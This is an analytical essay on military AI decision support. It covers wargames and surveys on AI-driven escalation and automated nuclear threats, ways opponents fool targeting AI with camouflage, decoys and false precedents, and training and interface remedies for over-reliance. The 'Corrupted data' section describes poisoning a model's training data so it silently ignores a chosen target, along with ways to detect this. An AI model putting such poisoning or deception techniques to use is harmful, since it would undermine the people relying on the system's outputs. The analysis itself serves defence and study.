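RAND, an American research institute, explored these problems in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers used the game to examine whether decisions at machine speed could produce escalation at machine speed.

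Junichi Fukuda's account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, gives the main moves:

1. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, a US cyber-attack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. This had little effect, because China's carriers were not very modernised.
2. The United States and Japan held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China watched.
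3. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship was among the losses.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
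6. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory.

The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued. Wong's team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but Wong said it was "a different game" once people had died.

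RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. In the model, an attack that kills a crew carries a higher risk of retaliation than one that destroys a drone, because the victim's government will be under more pressure to respond. China may have seen its attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk for this reason, according to Fukuda, but they led to the sinking of its submarine. RAND also found that allies may not see the replacement of crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment. Both findings can be true, because an ally may feel protected by forces that an enemy is less afraid to attack.

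Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, which is a mild way of tying one's hands. This signal is hard to read because an opponent can see a warship leave port but cannot see a software setting, and has to rely on what it is told. When the United States and Japan set their missile defences to full autonomy, China only watched, which could mean that it felt deterred, that it didn't understand the signal or that it had never planned to attack the exercise. Automatic missile defence also mainly threatens incoming missiles, so it should raise r more than e, although Patriot's record in 2003 shows that it can also kill friendly pilots.

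According to RAND, escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and the forces in the field are mostly machines, because a human can intervene and losses are less painful. The most dangerous arrangement is the reverse, in which machines make the decisions and the forces in the field are mostly people. In RAND's wargame, the United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. The safer arrangement put the United States and Japan at a disadvantage, because they were left reacting while China chose when to escalate.

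RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because a deliberate act has an unintended effect on the other side. Fukuda's list of moves better supports misunderstanding between the two sides as the cause. The one-ship blockade baffled the Americans, and the United States and Japan sank the submarine after deciding that China's conduct had become unacceptable, a decision they could have made at human speed.

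RAND calls the study exploratory. The autonomous systems existed only in the scenario, so their behaviour reflected what the game's organisers and players thought such machines would do. Without a second game in which neither side had AI, nobody can tell whether the same players would have exchanged missiles anyway. League and Dawson, in War on the Rocks, distinguish exploratory games like this from analytic ones, which control the variables and are run often enough for statistical analysis. Exploratory games are useful for finding possibilities that their designers had missed, such as the baffling blockade.

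### CSIS's games with a known and an unknown rival

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) comes closer to testing how people act against an opponent who takes advice from AI. In early 2023, CSIS ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players made decisions for Green State, a nuclear power with a treaty ally called Orange State. Orange was in a maritime dispute with Purple State, Green's nuclear rival. The players did not know that Purple's moves were scripted to escalate no matter what Green did.

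CSIS randomly split the players into two groups whose briefings differed only in the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group learned how Purple's capabilities compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how far Purple had built it into its decisions.

In the first round, each player picked three responses to the crisis from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Purple then struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing up to 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. In the third round, Purple attacked much more widely, hitting Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back. After each attack, players chose a military response and rated its nuclear risk from 1 to 6.

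| | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response to the crisis | A mix of diplomatic, economic and other measures | A similar mix | No |
| Perceived nuclear risk | Rose from round two to round three | Much the same | No |
| Part of the rival's network to attack | Decision-making | Weapons | No |
| Response to the wide attack | Limited strikes | More forceful conventional strikes | Yes |

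The third row covers the rival's battle network, meaning its linked sensors, communications, data processing, decision-makers and weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI discussed attacking the decision layer to slow the crisis and make it harder for Purple to retaliate at machine speed. They were wary of hitting data centres, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. CSIS's account is not entirely consistent here, because it also lists data processing among this group's preferred targets.

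Players who didn't know about Purple's AI preferred to strike Purple's weapons, because they thought such a strike would be quick and visible, could be kept limited, and would reduce Purple's ability to retaliate. Some worried that an attack on communications would leave Purple's models working from old data and giving worse advice. CSIS similarly warns that a state blinded by attacks on its network might set off an automatic nuclear response. An attack on a battle network can therefore lower r by weakening the defender, while raising e.

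In the simple model, uncertainty alone is no reason to use more force. A challenger who thinks r is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5 should act like one who knows it is 0.4. The players' discussions suggest two reasons the model leaves out. Destroying a missile launcher helps whatever software its owner uses, and a forceful move may reveal something about an opponent one doesn't understand. The group that didn't know about Purple's AI chose mid-level responses 23 times in the first round, compared with 14 in the other group, which CSIS interprets as probing. In the third round, players in the group that didn't know argued for escalating to de-escalate, with a stronger conventional response to make up for what they didn't know.

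CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but its games cannot show this. Both groups of players faced a rival with AI, so comparing them measures the effect of knowing about the rival's AI, not of the AI itself. CSIS acknowledges that future games should include a rival without AI.

The finding of equal nuclear risk is also weak, because each group had only about 14 people. An experiment of that size has a good chance of detecting only very large differences, of around one standard deviation, so a moderate rise in perceived risk could easily have gone unnoticed. Players also discussed the crisis with the rest of their group before choosing, so one persuasive player could have swayed several answers.

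The one significant result also needs caution because CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If knowledge of a rival's AI made no difference to any of them, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold. The finding that ignorance of a rival's AI leads to harder strikes is plausible and worth testing again, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to base plans on.

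### British MPs and an automated nuclear threat

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which a leader hands the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a computer. The Soviet Union came close to this during the Cold War with a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. An opponent who didn't attack had little to fear from Dead Hand as long as its sensors worked.

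Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether an aggressor could use automation too. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. Although Russia started the war, NATO is in the challenger's position because it must decide whether to attack and risk a nuclear launch.

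They ran three studies in Britain:

- In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two versions.
- In February 2024, about 1,060 others did the same, but without a sentence stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. This made the contrast between the versions less stark.
- In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions in random order, with the milder wording.

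In the first study, automation raised the average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out its threat by 12.3 percentage points. The share of people strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. In the second, automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. The MPs showed the opposite pattern:

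| MPs' answers | Putin decides | A computer decides | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a nuclear launch if NATO crosses the line | 38.5% | 39.1% | No |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.8 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Chance of an accidental launch if NATO holds back | 26.3% | 28.2% | No |

Support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when a computer would decide, equivalent to ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. An explicit threat under Putin's control raised opposition by 0.39 points compared with a vague warning from him, and automating the threat raised it by another 0.18.

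Oddly, MPs were more willing to back down from an automated threat even though they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. If uncertainty is the explanation, it had the opposite effect on CSIS's players, who hit harder when they were unsure about their rival's AI. But the situations were very different, since the MPs could still stay out of the fighting, while the players were already under attack and their scenario had no nuclear tripwire tied to a computer.

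In the first study, the automated threat deterred the public better than the ordinary one, even though it also raised their fear of accidents. Automation increased the perceived chance of an accidental launch if NATO held back by more than 13 points, about as much as it increased the perceived danger of crossing the line. A challenger who compared the two risks should therefore have been no more deterred than by an ordinary threat. People may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave way, which would make holding back safer in the long run. Or they may have reacted to a frightening situation without comparing the risks, as leaders in a real crisis might also do.

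The scenario made the automated threat unusually easy to believe by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that a real state is unlikely to show an enemy its launch software, and that any state that gains from such a threat has a reason to bluff. Spies, intercepted communications and a leader's public statements might help an opponent judge the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz think that partial belief could be enough. If the effect shrinks in proportion, a government that saw a 30 percent chance that the system was real would raise its estimate of the likelihood of a launch by about 4 points instead of 12.

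Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and argue strongly against building such systems. The studies support that description of the effects, since many respondents were ready to cross Putin's line in either version, including 42 to 47 percent of the public in the first study. Respondents also answered the survey without colleagues, allies or intelligence briefings that might have changed their minds.

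### Which results apply to machine advice

Most of this research concerns machines that act on their own rather than advise commanders. A machine that launches by itself is like an adviser whose commander always defers to it, so the British results may give an upper limit for the effect of advice. They can't show how much smaller the effect would be if the commander deferred half the time.

| Study | What the machine does | Advice or delegated action |
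|---|---|---|
| RAND | Advises Chinese commanders, and controls uncrewed forces on both sides | Both, without separating their effects |
| CSIS | Supports a rival's human leaders | Advice |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Launches a nuclear weapon | Delegated action |

Of the three studies, only CSIS's experiment is mainly about AI advice. It varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but not how far the rival's leaders deferred to it. An opponent might react differently to a general who checks every recommendation than to one who approves them all without checking, but none of the studies compared the two.

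Newer wargames have not filled the gap. In autumn 2025, Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a game in which an AI-enabled defensive system helped turn a crisis over Taiwan into one the players struggled to control. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes taking part alongside congressional staffers and China specialists, who played senior Chinese commanders. This put Americans on the side facing the AI system, which few games have done. But the system itself acted to defend Taiwan, so the game was about delegated action, and one participant's account can't show how often such a crisis would escalate. In the Taiwan game that Lamparth and colleagues ran, the AI weapon that misfired belonged to the players' own side.

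The challenger may have AI as well. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a RAND doctoral dissertation, uses game theory to model two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It suggests that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of success, making war cheaper, and increasing the political benefits of fighting. This again concerns machines that act rather than advise, but a challenger with better targeting advice could also expect to win more often.

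Each of these changes alters a term in the challenger's calculation. Attacking the first defender was worth +1.8. Cutting r from 0.4 to 0.3 raises that value to +3.6, while keeping r at 0.4 and halving L, the loss if the attack fails, raises it to +3.4. If both sides adopt AI and their gains in fighting ability cancel out, r returns to 0.4, but L remains lower and attacking is still more attractive than before. With L halved, the defender would need to raise r to about 0.64 to reduce the value of attacking to zero.

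The dissertation found less support for the political mechanism. In its scenario, robotic technology had no significant effect on the Russian public's support for military intervention. The dissertation recommends that the United States concentrate on technology that improves its chances of winning and makes mobilising cheaper, rather than technology that makes fighting cheaper. Better chances of winning and cheaper mobilisation make US commitments more credible.

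## How opponents try to mislead the machine and its users

An opponent can exploit over-reliance on a military AI system by making its advice wrong and counting on users to follow it. This does the most harm to a crew that trusts the machine, because the crew's accuracy falls almost as far as the machine's. An opponent can also exploit distrust by persuading users to reject the recommendations of a machine that is as accurate as before. Most public examples come from the war in Ukraine, but they show what armies have tried much better than whether the attempts misled any software.

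### Paint, dummies and false signals

Camouflage keeps the machine from detecting a real target, and a decoy makes it detect a false one. Users who trust the machine will overlook a camouflaged truck (an error of omission) or attack a decoy (an error of commission).

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting photographs of striped Russian army trucks. One caption called the paint "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones", according to a France 24 article that also ran as Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Ukraine was then expanding its drone strikes on supply routes far behind the front (Euromaidan Press, *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, 2026). Russia had already painted some of its most important aircraft to confuse weapons that match a target to an image,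 according to TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*.

A classifier learns to recognise trucks from pictures, hardly any of which show stripes. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas describes the painted trucks as "out of distribution". He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The experts Chapple interviewed in *Zebra Trucks* for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty agree. After retraining, the stripes could even help the classifier pick out military trucks, because civilian trucks don't have them.

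A person watching the video can recognize a striped truck, so the paint is most useful when software searches alone or when nobody rechecks the images the software leaves unmarked. The claim that the paint works is based on expert reasoning about classifiers rather than a count of trucks that drones missed.

The presence of dummies at the front also doesn't show that a machine made a mistake, because a dummy may fool a drone's pilot, its software or both. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that China is supplying Russia with growing numbers of inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports mannequins in trenches.

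A second kind of sensor or a longer look will often expose a decoy, since an inflatable tank has no hot engine and leaves no tracks. Camouflage is harder to discover because the machine gives no alert that would prompt anyone to look. To find out how much the machine was missing, a force would need people to search a random sample of the images in which the machine found nothing.

False signals can also make an enemy reveal itself. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a fake radio call near Pokrovsk in January 2025. Maurin, who now runs a company that develops decoys, pretended to be calling for help from a trench that Ukrainian troops were due to occupy the next day. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to check the trench, so the Ukrainians learned that Russia held it. The call fooled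 people, but Maurin says that the effect of such deception on automated classifiers is only proposed and has not been observed.

Wreckage suggests that the United States has been using air-launched decoys over Iran. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) links the decoys to the need to monitor Iran's damaged air defences. A defence that reacts to a decoy reveals that it still works, and perhaps what triggers it.

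### Corrupted data

An opponent can also tamper with what a model learns. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) draws on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with specialists in nuclear security and AI. It describes how an insider or a hacker could replace the training data, or how someone could plant errors in public data that a developer later collects. Hackers could also alter a sound answer on its way to the user's display.

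Ordinary testing may not reveal the damage. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 10 show a particular launcher, and corrupted data have taught the model to ignore that launcher. Even if the model misses all 10, its overall accuracy drops by only a tenth of a percentage point. Users still have good reason to trust the model in general, so they make errors of omission about the launcher the opponent wants to hide. Corrupted data could also cause errors of commission by making the model label something harmless as a target. Testing each kind of target separately, on data whose origin the force knows, would be more likely to expose either problem.

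The evidence for this method consists of laboratory research, argument and reports of training. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the Chinese army is teaching "counter-AI warfare". Its troops learn to feed junk or poisoned data into an opponent's systems and to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Leaders also drill their teams to notice when their own machines are wrong. This training shows that China takes the idea seriously, but not that the methods would work on a real targeting system. No enemy planted the outdated record of the school in Minab, but it shows how much harm one false entry can do.

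### More targets than a staff can check

A decoy can be useful even if a careful analyst would recognise it, because the analyst has to spend time on it. Suppose a targeting cell has an hour to check 20 candidate targets, half of them real. At three minutes each, it catches nine of the ten false ones. The opponent then adds 40 decoys that are good enough to get past the software. Suppose also that a one-minute check catches only half of the false targets, and that the cell never rejects a real one:

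| What the cell does | False targets it strikes | Real targets it doesn't get to |
|---|---|---|
| Checks 20 candidates for three minutes each, before the decoys | 1 | 0 |
| Checks all 60 for one minute each | 25 | 0 |
| Checks 20 of the 60 for three minutes each | About 2 | About 7 |

When an opponent floods the system with false targets, staff who shorten their checks make errors of over-reliance. Thorough checks prevent most wrong strikes, but most of the real targets then have to wait. Staff who lose patience and ignore the whole list have shifted to distrust. Warning signs can appear before any wrong strike. Detections per hour jump, the time spent on each check falls, and staff find more false targets than usual when they fully examine a few random candidates.

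In the closest wartime example, Russia has since 2024 mixed armed Shahed drones with unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya decoys, which carry a lens that gives them a similar radar signature. Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000 and cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms. A Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. If half the drones are decoys and the defenders fire one interceptor at each drone, they use two interceptors for every armed drone.

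Firing at something with an even chance of carrying a warhead can be the right decision, so defenders who do it are not necessarily over-relying on their radar. The decoys make that decision expensive. With Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptor, the two shots cost $5,000, so it matters much less whether the defenders can tell the drones apart. The raids are good evidence that decoys can drain a defence, but not that they can wear out the people who check a machine's recommendations. Maurin treats the claim that decoys use up analysts' attention as a hypothesis.

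The US Army wants to use similar methods. Its Cyber Center of Excellence has worked on electronic decoys meant to "raise the noise floor" around American forces, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is becoming a main task for uncrewed systems in the Army's new concept of operations.

### Attacks that look like routine

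An opponent can also mislead a system with real forces. In the earlier example of an army across a border, 300 vehicles heading for the frontier raised the estimated chance of an attack from 1 to 48 percent, because they would move like that on only 1 percent of peaceful nights. Suppose the opponent spends several months holding exercises that send the vehicles to the frontier one night in five. After the system learns from those months, the same movement raises its estimate to only about 4 percent.

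The 4 percent figure is correct given the evidence, but the opponent's exercises have made that evidence nearly worthless. A commander who takes the low figure to mean that nothing is happening makes an error of omission. If the developers never update the system, it will keep reporting a 48 percent chance one night in five. The staff will then learn to ignore it, and may reject the warning on the night it is right. The opponent can therefore use the same exercises to exploit either over-reliance or distrust, depending on whether the system is updated.

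Egypt misled human analysts in 1973 by holding repeated exercises near the Suez Canal. Israeli intelligence took the build-up before the October attack for another exercise. The case that AI could be misled in a similar way rests only on argument. Geist and Lohn point out that an opponent could behave in ways that set a false precedent in the training data, or move its forces in a pattern that misleads a trained system it cannot access. The best check is evidence that an exercise wouldn't normally produce and that is hard to fake repeatedly, such as field hospitals stocking up on blood.

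### Making a sound system look unreliable

An opponent may gain more by discrediting a machine than by deceiving it. If a machine is right 90 times in 100 and an officer working alone is right 70 times, persuading the officer to switch it off leads to 20 more wrong decisions in every 100. To do as much damage by deceiving the machine, even if the officer always follows it, the opponent would have to turn 20 of the machine's 90 correct recommendations into wrong ones.

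An opponent could undermine users' trust in a machine by publicising a real mistake, staging one, or arranging errors that look ridiculous to a person. If a classifier misses a truck painted in zebra stripes, its users might lose confidence in it for all trucks, although the error is little evidence of how it handles unpainted ones. But publicising an error also shows the other side's developers what to fix, so an opponent whose decoys are working has good reason to keep quiet about them.

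This is also an argument rather than wartime evidence. It has some support from forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, where people became less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes, but nobody in those experiments was trying to discredit the model. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that either mistrust or overtrust could keep the US military from benefiting fully from human-machine teams. To tell whether its distrust was justified, a force would have to compare the machine's record on ordinary cases before and after the notorious error, including the recommendations that officers rejected.

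### Opponents who trust their own predictions

Opponents may also rely too much on AI. China's military regards integrating AI as central to its modernisation, according to RAND (2026). An essay from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that planners in Beijing or Pyongyang might dismiss American warnings if they believed their software could predict US actions. The essay cites a Chinese paper from December 2023 about using commercial language models to outwit opposing forces.

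The earlier model of an attack on an island shows how a true warning could fail. Suppose a defender that means to fight always issues a warning and always resists effectively, while one that doesn't mean to fight bluffs half the time. The other values are as before, with a 1 percent risk of uncontrolled escalation and safe waiting:

| Challenger's estimate that the defender will fight | After the warning | Value of attacking |
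|---|---|---|
| 40%, without a prediction from AI | 57% | −1.3 |
| 10%, based on a prediction from AI | 18% | +5.7 |

Both challengers take the warning into account, but the one with the confident prediction attacks anyway. Attacking is a reasonable gamble if the prediction is sound. But if 40 percent was the better estimate, the challenger's leaders have made an error of commission and started a war that an honest warning should have prevented.

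They could discover the problem by writing down each prediction and later comparing it with what happened. But national leaders face few decisions about war, so the record would be short. Language models may also be unable to predict what a particular leader will do, since the older models in the Taiwan wargame by Lamparth and colleagues were poor at imitating differences between people.

Geist and Lohn make a similar point about prediction in general. A state that thinks it can foresee escalation might take provocative steps that it would have avoided if it were less certain. It might even convince itself that it has found a pattern of missile launches that the other side's AI would judge safe while the missiles were in flight. They also mention an optimistic proposal in which a state shares its advisory algorithm with its rival to prevent miscalculation, but the rival could then go right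 up to the threshold for escalation. None of this is based on tests with real leaders, and the Hudson essay acknowledges that better predictions could equally strengthen deterrence by showing an aggressor the true danger.

### Whether AI favours hiding or finding

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that better sensors and computers will favour the side that hides, although many strategists have expected them to make hiding impossible. The hiding side knows where its forces are and can model them exactly, while the searching side must work from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that plans decoys, fake signals and the placement of real equipment to keep the searcher from making sense of what it sees.

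Burdette and six colleagues give the fullest version of the argument in a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). One of the four competitions is between hiding and finding. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the report describes software that could time troop movements to gaps in satellite coverage and sometimes reveal real forces to increase confusion. The report gives two reasons to think this would work even against very capable AI.

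One reason is computational. Combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case quickly. If two sensors each detect ten vehicles, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair up the detections, but a fast method exists for finding the best pairing. A third sensor raises the number of combinations to about 13 trillion, and no comparably fast method is known for the general problem. The other reason is that reasoning cannot recover information that the sensors never collected.

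The computational reason is the weaker of the two. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and approximate methods often do well on ordinary ones. A searcher also doesn't need a perfect map to find one launcher. The lack of information is a more lasting limit, but more sensors can reduce it. New America lists the spread of military and commercial sensors among the developments that have made deception harder. *Train to Lie* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) says that units can no longer rely on hiding alone and need to learn to deceive.

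A searcher can also compare different kinds of sensor. An expert at RUSI, a British defence think tank, made this point about the striped trucks in France 24's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026): the paint's effect depends partly on whether the drone also has a thermal camera, and whether the truck is disguised from that too. The benefit depends on how the force combines the results. Suppose a camera, a thermal sensor and a radar each detect 90 percent of real launchers, each mistake half of the decoys for launchers, and err independently:

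| Rule for marking a launcher | Real launchers marked | Decoys marked |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects it | 90% | 50% |
| Any two of the three sensors detect it | 97% | 50% |
| All three sensors detect it | 73% | 13% |

Requiring all three sensors to agree removes most of the decoys but also misses more than a quarter of the launchers. This rule would always miss a launcher whose cover hid it completely from the thermal sensor, while a rule requiring only two to agree would still find 81 percent of such launchers. Cross-checking can therefore help a lot against decoys or against camouflage, but a rule strict enough to exclude good decoys makes hiding easier.

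*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), another RAND study, found that attacks designed to hide objects from an algorithm pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. The attacker needs to know a great deal about the system and often has no practical way to deliver the attack. Combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further. But the study also found that cheaper, more practical and more effective alternatives often exist that don't target the algorithm specifically. Its findings are therefore a good reason to worry less about patterns designed to fool an algorithm, but not about ordinary camouflage nets and dummies.

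The RAND studies are not independent of one another. Edward Geist helped write the 2018, 2019 and 2026 works, and Andrew Lohn worked on both the 2018 warning about subversion and the more sceptical 2022 study. The 2026 report is presented as a preliminary assessment. Its argument that the hider knows the truth is persuasive but incomplete, because the searcher has private knowledge too. The hider usually doesn't know which sensors are watching or how the software combines their data.

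The searcher probably has the advantage when the hider relies on a single trick that the searcher has time to study, such as one paint scheme. The hider's chances improve when it can coordinate many cheap decoys and change them faster than the searcher can retrain its models and recheck its targets. A field trial could measure this by hiding real vehicles among decoys, letting both sides adapt over several rounds, and scoring both the crew's and the software's decisions. Geist and Blumenthal expect the uncertainty to make states nervous, because a government that knows its rival can deceive it may not believe even honest reassurances.

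## What training, interface design and rules can correct

An armed force can decide when its people see a machine's recommendation, what appears beside it and how many recommendations each person handles in an hour, though not how well its opponents hide. Nearly all changes to how people receive recommendations take extra time, and several make people more likely to reject good advice, so correcting over-reliance can cause distrust.

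### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

If analysts record their own answer before they see the machine's, the machine's answer can't become their starting point. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a deliberate interruption that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Medicine and aviation used such interruptions, including checklists, before researchers applied them to AI.

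Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to find a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which was right for 75 percent of the meals, suggested a substitute and gave reasons. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others saw it only after they had given their own answer, waited a while or asked for it.

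| Share of questions on which participants | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Delaying the AI's suggestion more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI did much better still. The delay made no detectable difference over all the questions, probably because it also made people less likely to follow good advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes. The overall figures imply that when the AI was right, participants found the ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and about 67 percent if they had to wait.

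That is a gain of 19 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of roughly 5 when it is right. The two cancel out when the AI is right about 80 percent of the time, though the loss is too small to estimate precisely. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the method would correct 19 wrong decisions in every 1,000 and turn 45 correct decisions into wrong ones. If all 1,000 were recommendations to strike, the method would still be worth using for a commander who regards a wrongful strike as five times as bad as a missed target, but not for one who weighs the two errors equally.

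Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, especially among people who don't much enjoy hard thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar divide when people had to choose both the ingredient and its replacement, though both groups improved at the easier half of the task, spotting the ingredient.

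Users may also resist the methods that reduce over-reliance most, because people tend to find them frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In the meal experiment, participants who trusted and liked their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A headquarters that chose software by asking analysts which version they preferred could therefore end up with the one that misleads them most.

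Having analysts make their own assessment before they see the machine's takes almost as long as doing the work by hand. This is practical for a few dozen proposed targets but not as a remedy for errors of omission, because analysts would have to search all the imagery themselves before seeing any boxes, and could do so only for a sample.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that these designs still explain only the machine's own decision. It proposes software that helps people test the possibilities they are considering. For the truck under the trees, such software would list the evidence for a launcher and for a farm truck, without giving a verdict. The analyst then has no verdict to defer to, but also can't benefit from one when the machine is the better judge.

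### Practice with a system that fails

People who have watched a machine fail tend to check it more, so instructors can show trainees failures before a war. They can mix known errors into a set of recommendations, let trainees accept or reject each one, and then reveal the answers. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest training against automation bias could work, although that study did not isolate the effect of the cadets' training.

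Exercises in which the machine errs more often than it does in real use can teach trainees to reject good recommendations. Suppose instructors make 30 percent of the recommendations wrong to give trainees more practice, while the real machine is wrong 5 percent of the time. A trainee learns that a blurred outline is three times as common in false detections as in true ones. In the exercise, a blurred detection has a 56 percent chance of being false, so rejecting it is sensible. With the real machine, the chance is only 14 percent, so an analyst who kept the habit on the job would reject recommendations that are right six times in seven.

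Instructors can reduce this risk by telling trainees the real error rate and running a second exercise that matches it. Another option is to insert occasional test errors into daily work. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags, which keeps screeners looking for something they would otherwise almost never see. A targeting cell that did this would need a reliable way to withdraw a fake target before anyone fired at it.

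The medical evidence is mixed on whether training helps people resist their own biases. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about common errors made fewer mistakes in written cases of childhood bipolar disorder. In another experiment, medical students trained in cognitive forcing made as many diagnostic errors as before. Neither study tested how people respond to advice from a machine. The first may have succeeded because its cases were designed around the errors it had taught. If so, drills on the particular mistakes a system makes would be more promising than general lectures on bias.

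Training can also make people more willing to take advice. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review published in 2024, cites an experiment in which people who learned by observing others became less biased and used more advice. This could help officers who refuse sound recommendations. After a course, instructors should therefore measure both how often trainees accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice, because a class that rejects more bad advice may also be rejecting more good advice.

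### Stating accuracy under the conditions at hand

In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). A screen that showed 60 percent in a snowstorm would have displayed twice the machine's actual accuracy. The current system is surely better, but its accuracy presumably still varies with weather, terrain and season.

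A label with the right figure could reduce both errors, because the crew could use it to be more suspicious in snow and less so on a clear day. Reading it takes a second or two, so nearly all the work is in testing beforehand. The force has to collect images for each set of conditions, find out what was really there, and repeat the process whenever the developers change the model. This testing is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's aim of adopting new models within 30 days of release.

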